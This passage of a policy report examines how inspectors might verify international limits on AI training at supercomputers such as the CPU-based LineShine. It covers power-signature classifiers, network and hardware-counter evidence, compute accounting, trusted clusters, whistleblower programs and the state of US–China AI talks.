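| SP (fluid dynamics) | 94% | 84% |
| MG (multigrid solver) | 100% | 55% |
| EP (independent calculations) | 51% | 76% |
| CG (sparse equations) | 50% | 3% |
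| IS (sorting integers) | 17% | 100% |

The classifier did well with programs that worked the processors hard or used power in a distinctive rhythm. EP used power at a nearly constant rate, so the classifier had little to recognize. CG looked so much like other programs that the classifier almost never identified it.

Several jobs usually share a rack, so Copos and Peisert also added recordings together to imitate that mixture. This is reasonable because each node ran only one job and the nodes' currents add up. Average accuracy fell as they added more programs, mainly because of false alarms. It fell least for the heavy programs. With ten others in the mixture, the classifier still recognized MiniFE about 93 percent of the time.

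That is encouraging for anyone trying to detect AI training, which is also a heavy, long-running job. But none of the test programs involved AI, and the classifier could identify only programs it had already seen. The researchers didn't test it against users trying to avoid detection.

### Recognizing training on a GPU

More recent work does test AI jobs. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power use of one Nvidia H200 with a coil that senses changes in current. They took 930 five-second recordings at ten million readings a second, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy in a test that used language models that were not in its training data.

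Training was easiest to recognize when the chip was updating the model's weights. Most of the useful signal was below about 20,000 cycles a second, so a much slower and presumably cheaper sensor might be good enough. The Berkeley sensor would still miss most of that signal, because 120 readings a second can't capture anything faster than 60 cycles a second.

An accuracy of 97 percent would still produce many false alarms. If the classifier is wrong 3 percent of the time in both directions and one recording in 100 comes from a forbidden training run, it would raise 97 correct alarms and 297 false ones among 10,000 recordings. A long run produces many recordings, so inspectors can wait for a consistent pattern, but this doesn't help if some legitimate program always looks like training.

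Checking an operator's claim about a job may be easier than identifying an unknown job. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the supply current of an H200 GPU with the workload its operator has declared, using recordings that include training hidden within workloads declared as inference. Deliberate disguise makes this kind of monitoring less reliable, so results from cooperative users show its best-case performance.

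Researchers also need shared data to compare their methods. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) released recordings from a university supercomputer, with labels added by hand, and invited others to improve on its first classifiers. All the labelled jobs are AI training, so the challenge tests whether a classifier can distinguish between AI training jobs. It provides little evidence of whether a classifier can recognise simulations.

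### Network traffic and hardware counters

Programs also differ in how their nodes communicate. In a weather model, each node mostly exchanges data with the nodes that handle neighboring parts of the atmosphere. In the most common form of AI training, every node calculates its own adjustments to the weights, and the machine then combines them across all nodes. For the 6.3-billion-parameter satellite-image model trained on LineShine, one set of adjustments takes about 12.6 GB in a 16-bit format. Some simulations also add up numbers across all nodes, but usually only a few at a time.

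Copos and Peisert cite studies by Peisert and by Whalen and colleagues that classified scientific programs from their calls to MPI, the standard software for exchanging data between supercomputer nodes. Monitoring network traffic therefore looks like a promising way to find AI training on a CPU machine. It works less well for large models split across many nodes, because training them produces more varied traffic.

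Hardware counters are another source of evidence. These small circuits in a processor record how many instructions of each type it has executed and how often it has waited for memory. If the LX2's counters distinguish the 16-bit matrix instructions typical of AI training from 64-bit ones, they could be the best evidence of what LineShine is running. But the owner's software reads the counters, so an outsider would need some assurance that nobody had altered the readings.

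### Can these methods separate training from simulation on the same CPUs?

Inspectors could probably tell in many cases whether a supercomputer without GPUs is running AI jobs, but there seems to be no published test of this. The Berkeley experiment used CPUs but ran no AI jobs, and the H200 experiments used a GPU.

Some of the usual signs of AI training would mislead an inspector at LineShine. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests looking at the number of accelerators, steady use near peak speed and particular communication patterns. LineShine has no accelerators, and it reached only about 16 percent of peak speed in the satellite-image training. It reached 80 percent on Linpack, a 64-bit benchmark, so an inspector who went by speed would be more likely to identify the benchmark as AI training than the actual training.

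The number format is a better clue, but it has exceptions. The models of atomic forces trained on LineShine needed 32-bit arithmetic. If scientists start to imitate 64-bit arithmetic with 8-bit matrix engines, their simulations will also be harder to distinguish from AI using hardware counters. It would be best for an inspector to combine the number format with network traffic and power use, and to test the combination on LX2s running each kind of program.

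Mixed programs, such as LineShine's climate simulation that uses neural networks, are even harder to classify. A classifier might be equally justified in labeling such a program AI or simulation, so negotiators would have to decide how to count it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may also become harder to tell apart as their computations grow more alike.

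Many separate jobs on one machine are less of a problem, at least for large training runs. A run of 10^25 operations that used only a tenth of LineShine, among other people's jobs, would take about two years at the measured training speed.

### Accounting for the machine's time

Inspectors don't have to identify every program if they can account for nearly all of the machine's time. The owner declares its jobs, and inspectors check a sample and work out whether the time left over is enough for a forbidden run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting.

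Baker and colleagues set out several ways to do it. In the simplest, inspectors calculate how long the declared work should have taken:

node-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per node-hour × utilization)

Suppose LineShine's operators declare a training run of 10^25 operations. At the 15.7 percent utilization of the satellite-image model, the run takes about 37 million node-hours. If inspectors assume that good software could reach 40 percent, they will expect the run to need only 14.5 million, and the operators will have to justify the other 22.4 million even if they are honest. If inspectors accept 15.7 percent but the operators secretly reach 40, the 22.4 million node-hours left over are enough for a hidden run one and a half times as large as the declared one.

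The same problem exists on GPUs, but inspectors can compare a GPU site with many others. LineShine's software is still improving quickly, so nobody knows what utilization to expect. Baker and colleagues suggest giving owners technical help to reach the assumed efficiency, and checking whether the site's pattern of power use fits the declared job.

Inspectors could also estimate how many operations a machine performed by multiplying the energy it used by its operations per joule, but that rate depends on the program. In a day at 42.2 MW, LineShine could perform 1.9 × 10^23 operations in 64-bit Linpack, 1.3 × 10^23 in AI training at the measured speed, or 3.8 × 10^23 in AI training at 40 percent utilization. An energy meter can't show which of these happened, so the owner would have to produce the results of one of them.

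Inspectors could also repeat short stretches of a declared training run, as in Shavit's scheme. For LineShine, they would need either LX2s from the Shenzhen center, which they might not trust, or a version of the program for other hardware, which might give slightly different results.

### Six layers of evidence

The system that Baker and colleagues propose has to establish four things: that declared jobs are what the owner says they are, that those jobs follow the rules, that nobody ran undeclared jobs on known machines, and that there are no unknown machines. A violator needs to defeat only the weakest of these checks, so Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four.

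| Layer | What inspectors learn | Special processor needed? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which code and data each chip used | Yes | Existing features are probably too easy to defeat |
| Network taps | What processors send to one another | No, but the strongest taps need redesigned network hardware | Engineers still have to build and test them |
| Power and other sensors | Whether energy use fits the declared jobs | No | Simple sensors exist, but the analysis is unfinished |
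| Whistleblowers | What employees choose to report | No | Could start soon |
| Interviews | What employees reveal under questioning | No | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can find out | No | Already in use |

Only the first layer depends on records kept by the chip, and outsiders would have little reason to trust the LX2's records because its maker is unknown. Network taps suit this machine better because each node has only two processors, so most of the data in a large job has to cross the network, where a tap could read it. At full speed, one node could send about 17 petabytes a day, so taps would have to keep only a small random sample.

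The authors limit their proposals to sites with the computing power of thousands of high-end AI chips, and LineShine is large enough to be included. An appendix suggests that owners of AI data centers could move their non-AI work to CPUs so that inspectors needn't examine it. That made sense when CPUs were bad at AI, but it would now move work onto machines that inspectors need to check. The authors also propose checking whether an activity makes sense for its owner. Their example of a suspicious case is an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulation, but a national supercomputing center could make the same claim without raising suspicion.

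In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) similarly think that states could not verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, including training spread over many small sites and AI in military and intelligence work. Their scheme mainly combines simple verification hardware in each data center with a shared data center that both sides have checked and can use for confidential analysis. It focuses on AI-specialised chips, so negotiators would have to extend it explicitly to machines like LineShine.

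Physical limits could replace some of the monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. It explains that the slow links could carry the text a finished model produces, but not the data exchanged in training. This might work for a company that only serves AI models, but it would make a supercomputer unsuitable for large simulations, which also need fast links between groups.

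### When a site also does defense work

Governments use some of these machines for secret work. The Livermore laboratory runs nuclear weapons simulations on El Capitan, and the US government listed the Shenzhen center partly out of concern about weapons. An agreement would have to apply to both the United States and China, so the US government would have the same objections to inspectors as the Chinese government.

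In the Berkeley experiment, researchers recognized particular scientific programs from the current in one cable, so a foreign inspector with detailed power-meter recordings might learn which weapons programs a laboratory runs and how often. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on a simple sensor design and take apart a random sample of the sensors to look for hidden functions. Inspectors would read the results on site while the owner watched.

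A proposed "trusted cluster" would handle more sensitive data. It is a small computer in a building that both sides control. The inspecting side supplies and guards the computer, so it can trust the results. The owner controls the outer room and searches people as they leave. The owner's recordings, models and code can go in, but only a very short answer can come out, such as whether a job followed the rules. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

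*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that a computer all parties trust would be hard to achieve, and a weapons laboratory might refuse to put weapons code into any machine that a rival government supplied. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI hardware away from sensitive sites when possible, but this is hard to do when the same processor runs both AI and weapons work.

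The simplest compromise may be to exempt part of the machine from inspection. If the Shenzhen center reserved a tenth of LineShine for secret work and opened the rest to inspectors, the closed part would again need about two years to perform 10^25 operations, or nine months at 40 percent utilization. Inspectors would only have to confirm the closed part's size and power supply, and check that it had no fast connection to the rest. But ten sites with such exemptions could share a training run, and a limit that is safe today will become less safe as training methods improve.

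### Inspectors, employees and whistleblowers

Inspectors can find out things that sensors can't. An inspector at LineShine could count the cabinets (there should be about 89) and compare the job scheduler's records with the electricity meter. If a tenth of the nodes were running unrecorded jobs, around 4 MW of the site's power use would be unexplained.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the agency's methods and considers how each might apply to AI. The methods that Baker and colleagues borrow include cameras that show if someone has tampered with them and visits during construction to look for hidden rooms. Both require the host country's consent, which China often withheld when American officials wanted to inspect exported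 computers.

Large AI projects are also hard to keep secret because they involve so many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Inspectors could interview a project's employees separately about a few agreed subjects and look for contradictions.

A whistleblower program gives employees a safe way to come forward. Because the employer might monitor their phones and computers, Baker and colleagues suggest that the employer regularly send relevant staff to an office the inspectors control. If everyone goes for the same length of time, the visits don't reveal who talked. Inspectors could also offer money or asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission paid whistleblowers $600 million in 2023, which shows that rewards can bring people forward. However, reporting financial fraud is much less dangerous than reporting on a government's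 secret project.

A small, loyal and closely watched team might still keep quiet, and AI could reduce the number of people a project needs. Staff at defense sites already work under strict secrecy rules, so interviews there would probably be less useful.

Open supercomputing centers are easier to check because scientists from many institutions use them and notice when their jobs don't run. If LineShine spent 75 days on one undeclared model, hundreds of researchers might notice that the machine was unavailable. They wouldn't know why, but inspectors would know from their complaints where to look.

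### Has the US–China dialogue taken up verification?

In their reported remarks on a new AI dialogue, neither the US nor the Chinese government mentions inspections or any other way of checking a computing site. At their summit in late September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on the dialogue, which covers advanced AI, and on a channel for reporting incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 11 that the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" and wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

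Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected an incident-reporting system but doubted that the two countries would discuss comprehensive AI governance. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The next talks were still due on November 17, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

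An incident channel can work without verification, because a government that wants help or hopes to avoid a misunderstanding has reason to report incidents. A limit on training gives each side a reason to cheat, so it would need much stronger checks. The planned exchange on testing could still be useful later, since inspectors and owners would have to agree on how to test the models that owners declare.
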